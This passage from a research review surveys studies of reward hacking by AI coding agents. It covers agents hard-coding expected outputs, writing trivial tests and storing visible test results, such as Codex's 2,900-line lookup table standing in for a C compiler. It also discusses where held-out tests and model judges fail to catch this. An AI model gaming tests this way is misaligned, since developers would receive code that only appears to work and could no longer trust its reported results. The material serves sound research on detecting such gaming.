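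They tested OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI with models from 2025. Across all three, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Reading them by hand gave this breakdown:

| What the solution did | Number |
|---|---|
| Gamed the tests | 7 |
| Used a shortcut that works only for some inputs | 3 |
| Honest, but too slow | 3 |
| Honest, but missed an edge case | 1 |

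Four of the 14 alarms were false. The held-out tests also missed three of Claude's shortcut solutions, which passed every test. Some programs with stored answers failed even the visible tests, so comparing visible and held-out results would not have flagged them.

A GPT-5 judge that saw only the problem and the finished code did better. On the 145 problems with sound tests, it raised one false alarm on the Codex and Claude solutions and missed no case that Gabor and colleagues knew of. But they mainly reviewed solutions that at least one method had flagged, so a program that fooled every method would have escaped notice. They also had only 12 confirmed cases on which to compare judges.

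The held-out tests had a disadvantage in this comparison because they were a random sample from the same suite as the visible ones. If the suite rarely contained inputs on which a shortcut fails, both halves lacked them. The judge's task was also fairly easy, since stored answers stand out in a short contest program. Gabor and colleagues point to earlier work in which judges did substantially worse on larger software projects.

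A judge that looks for cheating also checks for less than held-out tests do. An honest program with a bug is not gaming, but it still earns a reward it shouldn't. Zhang tried using strong models to spot such programs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked a correct program above a false positive about 90% of the time when small models had written the code, but only 62% when it had written the code itself. Another strong model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, did no better on DeepSeek's programs. Stronger models' mistakes may be harder for any reader to see, although Zhang tested only two such models and only on MBPP.

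The remaining nine problems in EvilGenie had faulty tests, which accepted only one of several right answers or used illegal inputs. Codex hard-coded answers on four of these nine problems and on one of the 145 sound ones. Claude did so on three of the nine and three of the 145. Nine problems are very few, but the pattern matters for generated tests because an honest solution can't pass a wrong test, so storing the expected answer may be the only way to earn the reward.

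### Agents that search for a higher score

Gaming can also increase when no model is being trained. An agent can write many versions of a program, score each one on visible tests and build on the best. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper by researchers at Weco AI, studied this with three models from late 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5.

In one set of tasks, the agents had to speed up 43 *kernels*, small programs that run on graphics processors. The visible score was a kernel's speed on its own, and the held-out score was how fast a whole model trained with the kernel in place. In 73.8% of cases, the kernel became faster but training did not. In ten optimisation problems, where the held-out score covered more test cases, only the visible score improved in 46.8% of cases. On the kernels, the gap between the share of tasks with visible gains and the share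 with real gains grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

The paper counts all of these cases as reward hacking, but some probably involved no exploit. A kernel can be faster and still make no difference to training if it wasn't what slowed training down. When the agents were asked to review their own work for gaming after each new best score, the rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the kernels but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on the optimisation problems.

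More optimisation doesn't always lead to more gaming. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote the software around its agents and selected versions by a numeric grade. On 38 held-out combinations of a kernel and a training setting, later agents gamed the tests less often than earlier ones. The system hadn't used kernel tasks to select versions, and the experiment doesn't show which changes helped.

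The Weco AI group then moved to much larger programs in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which had agents build 30 systems from scratch, from a data-format parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combined features that the specification already required. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables and group rows separately, while a held-out test did both in one query.

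All the agents scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but their held-out scores differed widely. The paper's abstract reports that the gap between visible and held-out scores grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The main text gives the figure as about 27 points and identifies it as the trend in the 90th percentile, so it describes the worst runs, not typical ones. Code size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

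In the most extreme case, Codex had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table, which scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, it had written a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the held-out ones, but the search discarded it because its visible score was lower.

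Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, each feature worked alone but failed in combination with others, which can produce a large gap without any gaming. If a feature works correctly in 95% of situations, and a held-out test needs five features to work at once, the program passes about 77% of such tests, a gap of 18 points. Larger systems have more features that must work together, so the gap should grow somewhat with code size even when agents are honest.

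Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude had built under human supervision and that passed a well-known suite of more than 900 programs. The compiler scored 97.8% on their visible tests and 83.3% on the held-out ones, mainly because it failed to reject invalid programs. The suite used during its development contained only valid programs.

Showing the agents more demanding tests helped on only some tasks. With tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on one database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler.

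### Why the results differ

These studies disagree partly because they optimised different things and defined the gap differently:

| Study | What the optimisation changed | How the held-out tests differed from the visible ones |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang | The weights, over 250 short problems | Many more inputs for the same functions |
| Deng and colleagues | The weights, over nearly 1,000 short problems | The real tests instead of the model's own or a few examples |
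| Gabor and colleagues | One solution per problem, within ten minutes | A random part of the same suite |
| Zhao and colleagues | One large program at a time, over many versions | Features in combination instead of alone |

The most important difference is probably whether one trick works on many tasks. In Zhang's experiment, a wrong program earned a reward only on its own problem, so reinforcing it taught the policy little that would help on other problems. Writing an easy test function or storing the visible answers works on almost every problem, and each success makes the trick more likely on the next one. The runs with visible examples are good evidence for this, because hard-coding became dominant even though ordinary wrong programs earned the same reward. The experiments of Egashira and colleagues, in which a checker that accepted anything containing "python" ruined the policy, are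 also consistent with this explanation.

Search on a single task also can't average across problems, which partly cancels unrelated errors in training. If one exploit scores higher than the honest versions, the search will select it, as happened with the stored compiler results.

How much gaming a developer sees depends on the design of the held-out tests. Tests drawn from the same suite as the reward can expose stored answers, but they miss the same problems the rest of the suite misses. Tests that combine features find more failures, though many of these are honest mistakes. A developer who wants to detect both stored answers and failures on combined features needs to use both kinds of test and score them separately.

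Zhang's mild result comes from short functions and models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so it may not hold for stronger policies. *The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward stays effective as the policy improves. A direct test would repeat Zhang's comparison using a much stronger model and programs thousands of lines long.
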